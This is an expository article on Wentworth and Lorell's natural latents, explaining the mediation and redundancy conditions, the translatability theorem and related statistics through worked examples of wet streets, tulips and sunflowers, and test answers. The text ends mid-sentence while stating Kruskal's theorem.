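# Natural latents: the mediation and redundancy conditions

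## The two conditions and the ideas they rest on

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for what several observed quantities have in common and can be recovered from any one of them alone. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the idea in an online post in December 2023 and have revised it several times since. The definition uses ordinary probability theory and came out of a question about translating between models.

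Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same data and make exactly the same predictions about it. The internal structure of their models may still be completely different. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob has a large neural net that gives the same probabilities. Alice's model contains the die's bias, which nobody observes directly, and it is unclear whether Bob's model has to contain it too. W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous in philosophy. Wentworth and Lorell counter that people do seem to end up with shared concepts, since a small child can learn a word from a handful of examples and so must already have had most of the concept.

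They argue that the variables Alice can be sure of finding, in some form, in any model Bob might have are those that meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy. This is because a variable that meets both is a function of any variable Bob could use to explain how the parts of the data are related.

### The quantities

A small invented example can introduce the mathematics. A town has two streets. Rain falls on one night in four and wets both. On nights without rain, a cleaning truck washes each street independently with probability 1/3. The variable R is whether it rained overnight, and X₁ and X₂ are whether the first and second streets are wet in the morning.

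The joint distribution P[X₁, X₂] gives the probability of every combination: 1/3 that both streets are wet, 1/3 that both are dry, 1/6 that only the first is wet, and 1/6 that only the second is wet. Each street is wet on half of all mornings.

The entropy H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x] measures uncertainty about X in bits. The state of the first street has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. Rain has a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If the first street is dry, rain is ruled out, and if it is wet, the probability of rain is 1/2, so H(R|X₁) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits.

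Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Between the rain and the first street it is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. Between the two streets it is 0.08 bits, because the truck makes each street a less reliable sign of rain. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the same drop for someone who already knows Z. After seeing the first street and then the second, an observer is still unsure about the rain only if both are wet. This happens on a third of mornings, and the odds are then three to one in favour of rain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.27 bits, down from 0.5 after the first street alone, so I(R;X₂|X₁) is 0.23 bits.

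Two variables X₁ and X₂ are independent given a third, R, when P[X₁, X₂|R] = P[X₁|R] P[X₂|R]. The streets satisfy this because, for someone who knows whether it rained, the state of one street doesn't help in guessing the state of the other. Independence given R is equivalent to I(X₁;X₂|R) = 0. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* uses this equivalence to restate and prove one of Wentworth and Lorell's core theorems without graphs.

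The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂(P[x]/Q[x]), is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from the distribution P using a code designed for Q. Someone who thought the two streets were independent would give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The divergence of the true distribution from that one is 0.08 bits, the same as their mutual information. Mutual information is always the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals.

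The last tool is the Bayes net, a graph of variables and arrows that stands for a factorisation. Each variable contributes one factor, its probability given the variables with arrows into it. A graph with arrows from R to X₁ and from R to X₂ stands for P[R] P[X₁|R] P[X₂|R]. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* treats a graph as a claim about an existing distribution, whereas people normally draw one to build a distribution. The claim can be true, false or nearly true, and its error is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the product that the graph prescribes. For the two streets, the graph with X₁ and X₂ and no arrow between them has an error of 0.08 bits. An arrow permits dependence without requiring it, so fully independent variables satisfy every graph over them.

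The diagram Λ ← X → Λ represents the condition that X screens Λ off from itself, which can hold exactly only if X determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the diagram's error reduces to H(Λ|X), which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* glosses as the average number of bits needed to specify Λ for someone who has X. Throughout this literature, "approximately determined" means low conditional entropy. Low entropy implies that a good guess exists, but the converse can fail. For example, a variable that equals 0 on 99 days out of 100, and otherwise takes one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values, is easy to guess but has an entropy of about 10 bits.

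### What counts as a latent

The definition of a latent variable used here requires much less than the hidden cause, such as rain, that statisticians tend to have in mind. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell point out that once Alice and Bob agree on P[X], the distribution of the observables, each can choose only P[Λ|X], the rule for sampling the latent Λ given the observables. According to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, any such rule defines a latent, whether or not anything in the world generated the data that way.

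In the streets example, the latent "rain" is just a rule for answering yes or no based on the state of the two streets. If both are wet, the answer is yes with probability 3/4, and otherwise it is no. "Copy the state of the first street" and "always answer 0" are also latents.

When both streets are wet, Alice and Bob might each draw a random answer, and the rules so far don't specify whether they draw separately or share a draw. In the March 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two latents are independent given X. They add that Alice can always ensure this by resampling, replacing her latent with a fresh draw from P[Λ|X]. The issue doesn't arise if her latent is a function of the observables.

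The agents must also assign the same distribution to X, but X need not cover everything they know about, and they may disagree about the rest of the world. They must agree on how to divide X into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, but the mathematics works for any division, and much depends on which one the agents choose. Each agent's latent must explain all the dependence between the parts. Exact agreement on P[X] is a strong assumption, because small differences between the two predictive distributions can sometimes cause large failures in the theorems. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* names this as the main remaining loophole, although the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment.

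### Mediation and redundancy

For two observables, Λ satisfies mediation if they are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂|Λ] = P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ].

A latent with this property is a mediator. Λ satisfies redundancy if each observable on its own determines it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with this property a redund. A natural latent is both at once.

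The two conditions constrain a latent in opposite ways. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that the parts share, and a redund as containing essentially only shared information. A large enough latent, such as a complete copy of X₁, always satisfies the mediation condition, and an empty latent always satisfies the redundancy condition. Rain is a mediator between the streets but not a redund, because someone who sees a wet street can't be sure whether it rained.

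With n observables, mediation becomes P[X|Λ] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ|Λ], and redundancy, which has to hold for every Xᵢ, can reasonably be defined in two ways. Strong redundancy requires that any single observable be enough to recover the latent, while weak redundancy requires only that any n − 1 of them be enough. The two are equivalent when n = 2. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates strong redundancy with a thermometer, which gives the same reading wherever one dips it into a bucket of water at equilibrium, and weak redundancy with 999 rolls of a biased die, which determine the bias about as well as 1,000 do. Intermediate versions also exist. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests specifying, for each latent, which subsets of the observables are enough to recover it.

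Weak redundancy is closer to the original question. If Alice and Bob look at a spreadsheet with n columns, the guarantee Alice wants requires only the weak condition, by the argument in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*. The reasons to use the strong condition are mostly practical: it gives much tighter error bounds, and one can often satisfy it easily by grouping many observables into two or three large chunks.

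The other choice is how much randomness the latent may contain. The deterministic version, expressed by the formula with f₁ and f₂, requires H(Λ|Xᵢ) to be zero or close to it, which leaves little room for noise. The stochastic version requires only that, given one observable, the other adds no information about the latent: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0. If Alice takes an exact natural latent and appends a coin toss unrelated to the data, the result is still an exact natural latent under the stochastic version, but its redundancy error under the deterministic version is one bit.

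Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because I(Λ;X₂|X₁) cannot exceed H(Λ|X₁). Conversely, if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose error is larger by at most a constant factor. Lorell proved this in August 2026 with the proof checker Lean, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*.

The sources use the same name for all of these versions. The first post used weak, stochastic redundancy, and so did the March 2025 version of the paper, where the standard example was a photograph of a bicycle whose colour is still clear when any one pixel is hidden. The September 2025 paper uses the same example but requires that any one small patch of the picture reveal the colour. This is strong, deterministic redundancy, H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. The post that accompanied the new paper, also called *Natural Latents*, attributes the change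 to an ugly caveat that the stochastic version had added to every result in the earlier paper.

The table collects the forms. X₋ᵢ stands for all the observables except Xᵢ, and ε is the permitted error in bits.

| Condition | Exact form | Approximate form |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation, two observables | P[X₁, X₂ ∣ Λ] = P[X₁ ∣ Λ] P[X₂ ∣ Λ] | I(X₁; X₂ ∣ Λ) ≤ ε |
| Mediation, n observables | P[X ∣ Λ] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ ∣ Λ] | D(P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ ∣ Λ]) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ ∣ Λ) − H(X ∣ Λ) ≤ ε |
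| Strong redundancy, deterministic | Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i | H(Λ ∣ Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i |
| Weak redundancy, deterministic | Λ = gᵢ(X₋ᵢ) for every i | H(Λ ∣ X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i |
| Strong redundancy, stochastic | P[Λ ∣ X] = P[Λ ∣ Xᵢ] for every i | I(Λ; X₋ᵢ ∣ Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i |
| Weak redundancy, stochastic | P[Λ ∣ X] = P[Λ ∣ X₋ᵢ] for every i | I(Λ; Xᵢ ∣ X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i |

All the errors are in bits, so a proof can add them up as it goes from one diagram to the next. With two observables there are three errors, one for mediation and two for redundancy. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* takes the largest of the three as the total, while the Lean proof uses their sum.

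An approximate natural latent is interesting only if its errors are small compared with the information that the observables share. In the streets example, rain has a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 0.5 bits, or 0.23 by the stochastic measure. A latent that always equals 0 carries no information, so it has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the streets, 0.08 bits. Its total error is smaller than rain's by either measure. If ε is large enough, some natural latent exists for any data, as one reply in the same discussion concedes.

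## Tulips and sunflowers: an exact natural latent

Suppose a field contains equal numbers of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and less than a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and more than a metre and a half tall. Each plant has a height class, X₁, and a colour class, X₂, both numbered from 1 to 10. Tulips fall in classes 1 to 5 for both, sunflowers fall in classes 6 to 10 for both, and within each species every combination is equally common. So 50 of the 100 combinations have a probability of 1/50 each, and the other 50 never occur. On a ten-by-ten grid, the possible combinations form two five-by-five blocks that touch only at a corner.

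### Checking the two conditions

Before anyone looks at the plant, the entropy of its colour is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Its height rules out five of the ten colours and leaves the other five equally likely, so the entropy drops to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X₁;X₂) = log₂ 10 − log₂ 5 = 1 bit.

The obvious latent is the species, which labels the block. It satisfies mediation because each of the 25 combinations of height and colour found among tulips has probability 1/25 = 1/5 × 1/5. If you already know that a plant is a tulip, knowing its exact height doesn't help you guess its exact shade, and the same is true of sunflowers. The species satisfies redundancy because a plant in height classes 1 to 5 is always a tulip, and so is a plant in colour classes 1 to 5. All three errors are therefore zero.

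Other latents fail one condition or the other. A constant latent accounts for none of the mutual information between height and colour, so its mediation error is the full bit. A latent that records both the exact height and the exact colour is a mediator but not a redund, because someone who knows only the height lacks H(X₂|X₁) = 2.32 bits of it.

The table also includes two latents between these extremes. One is a copy of the height. The other separates short tulips (height classes 1 and 2) from tall ones (3 to 5) and puts all the sunflowers in one group.

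| Latent Λ | Mediation error I(X₁;X₂ ∣ Λ) | H(Λ ∣ X₁) | H(Λ ∣ X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Species | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short tulip, tall tulip or sunflower | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Height | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Height and colour | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The species has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the mutual information, and this is no coincidence. If Λ is any redund, then X₁ already includes it, so I(X₁;X₂) equals I(X₁,Λ;X₂), which splits into I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Since X₂ also determines Λ, the term I(Λ;X₂) is just H(Λ). Therefore

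I(X₁;X₂) = H(Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, obtains the same identity from a diagram of overlapping entropies. The identity implies that a redund's entropy is at most the mutual information between the observables, and that the redund is a natural latent exactly when the two are equal.

The example would still work without many of its simplifications. If only a quarter of the plants were tulips, the entropy of the species and the mutual information would both fall to 0.81 bits. Heights could bunch around the middle of each species' range, as long as shade didn't depend on height within a species. The botanist could also number the classes in any order. That would scatter the two blocks over the grid and make them hard to see, but it wouldn't change any of the entropies.

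### When an exact natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell turn the pattern into a general condition. Two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1,

and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value.

Both directions follow from the definitions. If Λ is a natural latent, then by redundancy there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and by mediation X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Conversely, if f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and the observables are independent given this common value, let Λ be that value. Then Λ satisfies redundancy because each observable determines it, and it satisfies mediation by the assumed independence.

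Wentworth and Lorell call the equation a deterministic constraint between the observables. In the tulip and sunflower example, the constraint is that a plant's height is in the upper five height classes exactly when its colour is in the upper five colour classes. Constant functions always satisfy the equation, so independent observables also have a natural latent, although it carries no information.

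The condition doesn't specify which functions to try. Ten heights can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, but a simple search finds the only candidate worth testing. An example is a smaller field with four heights and four colours, where the classes are in no helpful order. The entries are probabilities in 24ths.

| | Colour A | Colour B | Colour C | Colour D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
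| Height 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Height 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Height 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

To find a group, we start with any combination that can occur, such as 1B, and add every possible combination in the same row or column, which brings in 1D and 3B. Repeating this step for 1D and 3B adds 3D, and repeating it for 3D adds nothing. This group contains heights 1 and 3 with colours B and D. The combinations 2A and 4C each form a group with a single member.

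The next step is to test whether height and colour are independent inside each group. In the group of four, this requires the products along the two diagonals to be equal, and they are, since 2 × 3 = 6 × 1. In the single-member groups, height and colour are automatically independent. The group label is therefore a natural latent with three values, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, so height and colour have 1.5 bits of mutual information.

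The search works because a redund has the same value throughout a group. Two combinations in the same row have the same height, so f₁ gives them the same value. Two in the same column have the same colour, so f₂ gives them the same value. Every redund is therefore a function of the group label. The label is also a redund, because each height and each colour belongs to only one group. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) describes the label as the maximal common variable of the pair, unique up to relabelling. Its entropy is called the Gács–Körner common information.

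If the group label fails the independence test, no coarser redund can pass it. When height and colour are independent given some redund, every height that can occur with a given value of the redund can occur with every colour that can. Those combinations fill a complete rectangle, which is a single group, so the redund merges no groups. The small field has five redunds: the group label, the constant, and the three that merge two of the groups. Merging the two single-member groups, for example, gives a redund with an entropy of 1 bit and a mediation error of half a bit.

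*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) identifies two ways for a group to fail the test. Either some rectangle of four cells has three possible combinations and one impossible one, or all four are possible but the diagonal products differ. Moving 1/24 of the plants from 1D to 3D causes the second kind of failure, because 2 × 4 is not 5 × 1. The groups stay the same, but the smaller field no longer has an exact natural latent, and its group label has a mediation error of about 0.0035 bits.

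Adding randomness to the latent doesn't change this. Suppose a latent satisfies only the stochastic redundancy conditions, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0. Then the probabilities of its values are the same for all possible combinations in a row, and for all those in a column, so they too are constant across a group. Csirmaz also shows that, for each pair of observables that fails the test, there is a positive lower bound on the total of any latent's three errors. In the altered field, this bound is between 0 and 0.0035 bits.

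The search extends to more than two observables under strong redundancy. Two combinations belong in the same group if they have the same value for at least one observable, and all the observables must be independent of one another within each group.

### Why impossible combinations matter

If every height could occur with every colour, the search would put all the combinations into one group. The only redund would then be the constant, which mediates only if the observables are independent. So a distribution with no zero probabilities has an exact natural latent only if its observables are independent, and that latent is the trivial one. In the example of the two streets, all four combinations of wet and dry can occur and the streets are not independent, so neither rain nor anything else is an exact natural latent.

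Zeros are necessary for a non-trivial latent, but they are not enough. Boege draws a graph with a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between two values that can occur together. The groups are the connected pieces of this graph. With ten heights and ten colours, 19 lines are enough to connect all 20 dots, so a distribution can have 81 zeros and still have only a constant redund. This happens, for example, in a field where height class i occurs only with colour classes i and i + 1, and all 19 possible combinations are equally likely. Height and colour then have 2.35 bits of mutual information, more than twice as much as in the field of tulips and sunflowers. Yet the only questions about a plant that can be answered both from its height alone and from its colour alone are those with the same answer for every plant.

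When each observable has only two values, the graph can split into two pieces only if each value of X₁ occurs with exactly one value of X₂. The observables are then copies of each other, perhaps with the labels swapped.

Under a rule of inference that statisticians call the Intersection property, a variable A is independent of the pair (X₁, X₂) if it is independent of X₁ given X₂ and of X₂ given X₁. Those two premises are the stochastic redundancy conditions, with A as the latent. The rule does not always hold, and any non-constant redund is a counterexample. According to Boege, the best-known way to guarantee the rule is to assume that all probabilities are positive, but a connected graph is enough, a result that statisticians, information theorists and algebraists each reached independently. They have mostly wanted to exclude the counterexamples, because the rule simplifies the theory of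 graphical models, whereas Wentworth and Lorell are looking for them.

Since the exact condition depends on which combinations are impossible, a tiny change in the probabilities can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose one plant in a thousand is a dwarf sunflower with colour class 6 and height class 5, and the rest of the field is unchanged. The dwarf has the height of a tulip and the colour of a sunflower, so it links the two blocks into one group, and the field no longer has an exact natural latent. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard describe the same effect in *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016) for two large components joined by a single link of very small weight.

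For most purposes, though, the field has barely changed. The species, judged by colour, has a mediation error of about 0.002 bits, and knowing only a plant's height leaves about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about its species on average. Salamatian and colleagues study data compression, where a common variable saves space. In the original field, one observer who reports heights and another who reports colours need a total of 6.64 bits per plant if they work separately. If they transmit the species only once, they need 5.64 bits, the minimum possible. To handle exceptions such as the dwarf, the paper adds a helper who reports when the two observers' versions of the common variable disagree. In the field, this would take about 0.011 bits per plant.

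Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate. The exact case is still useful because its theorem can be proved in a few lines.

### Any mediator determines any redund

Suppose the gardener has planted the field in beds, and height and colour are independent within each bed, so that the bed is a mediator. Then no bed can contain both species. If a bed were 70% tulips and 30% sunflowers, independence would require 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of its plants to have the height of a tulip and the colour of a sunflower, and the field contains no such plants. So anyone who knows a plant's bed also knows its species, even though the beds were not defined by species.

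The general theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. To prove it, write Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. But they are also equal. For any value v, let p be the probability that Λ′ = v given λ. Then

p = P[f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ] = P[f₁(X₁) = v | λ] · P[f₂(X₂) = v | λ] = p².

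The only solutions are p = 0 and p = 1. The probabilities of all the values add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Each λ therefore determines the value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Mediation makes two variables independent, and redundancy makes them the same variable. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The argument needs only two observables, even when there are more. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, and their version also allows small errors in the two conditions.

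*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* offers an alternative for readers who object to putting latents from different models into one joint distribution. Its version of the proof works almost unchanged when entropy is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. The theorem then applies to particular data and latent values, without probabilities.

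Three corollaries follow for a natural latent, which is on both sides of the theorem at once.

Because the species is a redund, every other mediator determines it and so has at least as much entropy, which makes the species the smallest mediator. In the table for the original field, every latent with a mediation error of zero determines the species, which can be read off from the height, from the height and colour together, or from the three-way label that separates short and tall tulips.

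Because the species is a mediator, it determines every redund, which makes it the largest redund. Anything an observer could learn equally well from the height alone and from the colour alone is a function of the species.

If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they differ only in the names of their values. Someone might call the plants "type 0" and "type 1", or define the types by measurements that botanists don't use, but they would still divide the field the same way.

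Every pair of observables has a largest redund, the group label, even when that label is constant or leaves some dependence unexplained. But a smallest mediator, one that every other mediator determines, exists only if there is a natural latent. The converse of the translation theorem holds for the same reason.

### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice and Bob have both studied the field. Alice's model contains a mediator Λᴬ, and Bob's contains a mediator Λᴮ. Alice wants to be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ turns out to be.

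If her latent is the species, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines it, because the species is a natural latent and therefore the smallest mediator. If Bob thinks in terms of beds, for example, a dictionary from his terms to hers lists each bed with its species, and they can complete it by looking at the height or colour of one plant from each bed.

Conversely, only a natural latent has this guarantee. A copy of either observable is always a mediator, so Bob could have chosen Λᴮ = X₁ or Λᴮ = X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, the height alone and the colour alone must each determine it. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

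Suppose Alice prefers to distinguish short tulips from tall ones. Her three-way latent explains all the dependence in the field, and she may have good reasons to use it. But if Bob's latent is the colour, he can tell her that a plant is a tulip but not whether it is short. The distinction is a real feature of the plants, but Bob doesn't need it to account for the relation between height and colour.

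Together, the two directions form what Wentworth and Lorell call the guaranteed translatability theorem. Alice's mediator is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent. They suggest that scientists could use this to protect their concepts against future changes of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its latent is natural over them, then any new theory that makes the same predictions and explains all the dependence between those parts must contain the old concept in some form.

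The theorem rests on the same three assumptions as before. Alice and Bob make equal predictions, they agree on the division into observables, and Bob's latent mediates. Critics have disputed the second assumption. In the exact version, equal predictions include agreement on what is impossible. If Bob's model allows for one dwarf sunflower in a thousand and Alice's doesn't, height mediates in both models, but in Bob's it no longer determines the species.

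Wentworth and Lorell defend the assumption that Bob's latent mediates on the grounds that people normally aim for this when they build a model with latents. But Bob could predict just as well without a mediator. He might store the 50 possible combinations in a list and have no latent, or he might have one, such as soil quality, that explains only some of the dependence. The theorem guarantees Alice nothing about a latent of that kind.

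Even when all three assumptions hold, Alice knows only that a function from Bob's latent to hers exists, not what it is. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the agents would still need to work out which words refer to which latents. The function's existence also does not show that Bob has the concept of a species in any ordinary sense. If his latent is a complete record of every plant's height and colour, the species is a function of it, but so is every other way of sorting the plants.

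Arguing that Bob would single out the species requires assumptions about how he thinks as well as what he predicts. Wentworth and Lorell offer two, as intuitions rather than theorems. If Bob has to predict colours from heights and can pass only a little information from one part of his reasoning to another, he has a reason to pass on the smallest mediator. If he wants conclusions that still hold when he loses one of his inputs, he has a reason to keep track of the largest redund. In the field, both reasons lead him to the species.

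## Answers on a test: mediation without redundancy

A plant's height is enough to tell whether it is a tulip or a sunflower, but one answer on a test isn't enough to tell how much a person knows. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have long worked with hidden variables like a person's knowledge. They required such a variable to mediate between the observables, but didn't require each observable to reveal it.

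### Older versions of mediation

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, traces the quantitative study of latent variables to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who tried to explain why measures of different school abilities are correlated. Spearman proposed a general intelligence, g. In the factor model that came out of this work, each standardised score is a multiple of a common factor F plus an error of its own:

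Xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ.

The multiplier λᵢ is the item's loading. In the basic model, the errors are uncorrelated with F and with one another. If everything is normally distributed, this makes the scores independent given F.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced a version for categorical answers in 1950. In a latent class model, the population consists of a few hidden classes, and within each class a person's answers to different questions are independent. Agresti (2013), in *Some Remarks on Latent Variable Models in Categorical Data Analysis*, quotes a 1968 textbook in which Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry call this the "axiom of local independence" and treat it as the defining property of their models. The formula is the same as for mediation with n observables.

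Philosophers call the mediation condition screening-off. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause and are independent both when it occurs and when it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to one of Reichenbach's examples. The two leading actors of a theatre troupe usually eat together, and on one day in ten the food is tainted. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 otherwise. Both are ill on 7.3% of days, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. Tainted food mediates between the illnesses, but neither illness is enough to establish that the food was tainted. If one actor is ill, the probability that it was tainted is 47%, and even if both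 are ill it is only 88%.

Reichenbach's principle is about causes, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's definition is only about probabilities, so a latent can satisfy the definition without being a common cause. In an example by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a factory starts a process that yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, and a pollutant always appears along with it. Starting the process causes both substances but doesn't screen them off from each other, since they appear together with probability 0.8, not 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A latent that records whether the chemical appeared does make them independent. It is an exact natural latent, because it can also be determined from either substance, but it records an effect and not an earlier cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that some common causes don't meet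 Reichenbach's conditions and some things that meet them aren't common causes.

### One answer or five

Suppose half the people who take a test know the material. Let Λ be 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. People who know the material answer each question correctly with probability 0.9, and the rest do so with probability 0.1. Given Λ, the answers are independent of each other.

Two answers match if both agree with Λ or neither does, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. Then

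I(X₁;X₂) = 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits,

H(Λ|X₁) = h(0.1) = 0.469 bits.

Λ accounts for all the dependence between the answers, so the mediation error is zero. But redundancy fails, because a right answer still leaves one chance in ten that the person doesn't know the material. The stochastic redundancy error is also well above zero, at I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0.211 bits. As with rain and the two streets, a constant latent has a smaller total error than Λ by the deterministic measure, at 0.320 bits.

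If each observable is a group of five items instead of one, it leaves much less uncertainty about whether the person knows the material. Only the number of right answers matters, and k right answers make the odds of this 9²ᵏ⁻⁵ to 1. In 59% of groups, all five answers are right or all five are wrong, which leaves almost no uncertainty. In another 33%, the answers split four to one, which leaves 0.015 bits. The remaining 8% split three to two, which gives odds of nine to one and leaves 0.469 bits, the same as a single answer. The average is 0.043 bits, and most of it comes from the three-to-two splits.

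| Items in each group | H(Λ ∣ one group) | Mutual information between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.995 |

The last column is also the mediation error of a constant latent. With groups of five items, that error is more than twenty times Λ's redundancy error. Λ still mediates exactly, since groups with no items in common are independent given Λ. Its redundancy error never reaches zero, because people of either kind can produce any pattern of answers.

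Grouping can also repair some failures of local independence. Suppose two items are about the same reading passage, and anyone who slips on one slips on the other. Their answers are then identical, and the mediation error between them is 0.469 bits. If both go into the same group of five, Λ again mediates exactly between that group and any other. But the pair gives only as much information about Λ as one item, so the group leaves 0.078 bits of uncertainty about Λ instead of 0.043.

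Another failure occurs when the classes are too coarse. If some people who know the material know it better than others, their answers will be correlated even within the class. Andrich, in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, points out that the Rasch model, which has a term for each person's ability, places local independence at the level of the person, not the class. Using ability as the latent restores mediation but makes redundancy harder to satisfy, because each group of answers now has to reveal a person's exact ability and not just their class.

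### How cheaply one can make a mediator

Mediation alone gives Alice little assurance about Bob's model. If his latent is a copy of the first answer, it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about her latent.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that two-valued variables X₁, …, Xₙ have a joint distribution if and only if there is a hidden variable given which they are all independent. If there is such a hidden variable, averaging over it gives a joint distribution. For the other direction, they number the 2ⁿ possible patterns of values and let Λ be the number of the pattern that occurs. Every Xᵢ is constant given Λ, so the Xᵢ are independent given Λ.

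A ten-item test has 1,024 possible answer patterns, and their "common cause" is just the completed answer sheet. The construction works equally well if the items are unrelated. Suppes and Zanotti themselves write that its artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. In the test described above, seeing one answer leaves 4.7 bits of uncertainty about this latent, ten times as much as for Λ.

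The theorem does rule out a hidden variable when there is no joint distribution, which is why they relate it to quantum mechanics. For example, three variables with values 1 and −1 and means of zero can't all have pairwise correlations of −0.5. Their three pairwise products always add up to either 3 or −1, so the sum can't average −1.5. But Alice and Bob start from an agreed joint distribution, so the theorem's condition always holds for them.

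A mediator can be easy to construct even if it doesn't determine the observables. Suppes and Zanotti also consider two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, they add a third variable whose correlation with each is √ρ, which makes the partial correlation between the original two, given the third, zero. For example, if ρ is 0.64, the third variable's correlation with each is 0.8. Two answers on the test, coded as 1 and −1, have the same correlations with each other and with Λ. So the existence of such a variable is not evidence that anything like knowledge lies behind a correlation. Agresti cautions against reification, which means acting as if an assumed latent variable truly measures the characteristic of interest.

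### What identifies a latent class model

Statisticians usually avoid trivial mediators by restricting the latent's form, most often by fixing the number of classes. They then ask whether the distribution of the observables determines the model's parameters, which here are the class sizes and each class's answer probabilities. If it does, the parameters are identifiable. Identifiability assumes the distribution is known exactly, so it doesn't depend on sample size.

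For two items, fixing the number of classes isn't enough. Consider only latents that split the population in half, and suppose the first item agrees with the latent with probability a and the second with probability b. The two answers match 82% of the time whenever

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.64.

The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.9, 0.95 and 0.856, or 1 and 0.82, and the latent would mediate exactly in each case. With the last pair, the latent is a copy of the first answer.

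With a third item, we can work out how often each item agrees with the latent. If each pair of answers matches 82% of the time, the three products of this form all equal 0.64, so each factor is 0.8 and each item agrees with the latent with probability 0.9. The only other solution is 0.1 for all three, which swaps the names of the classes.

A theorem by Joseph Kruskal covers the general case of three observables and r classes. For each observable, write a matrix with one row per class that gives the probabilities of the possible answers. Its Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If no class is empty and the ranks satisfy

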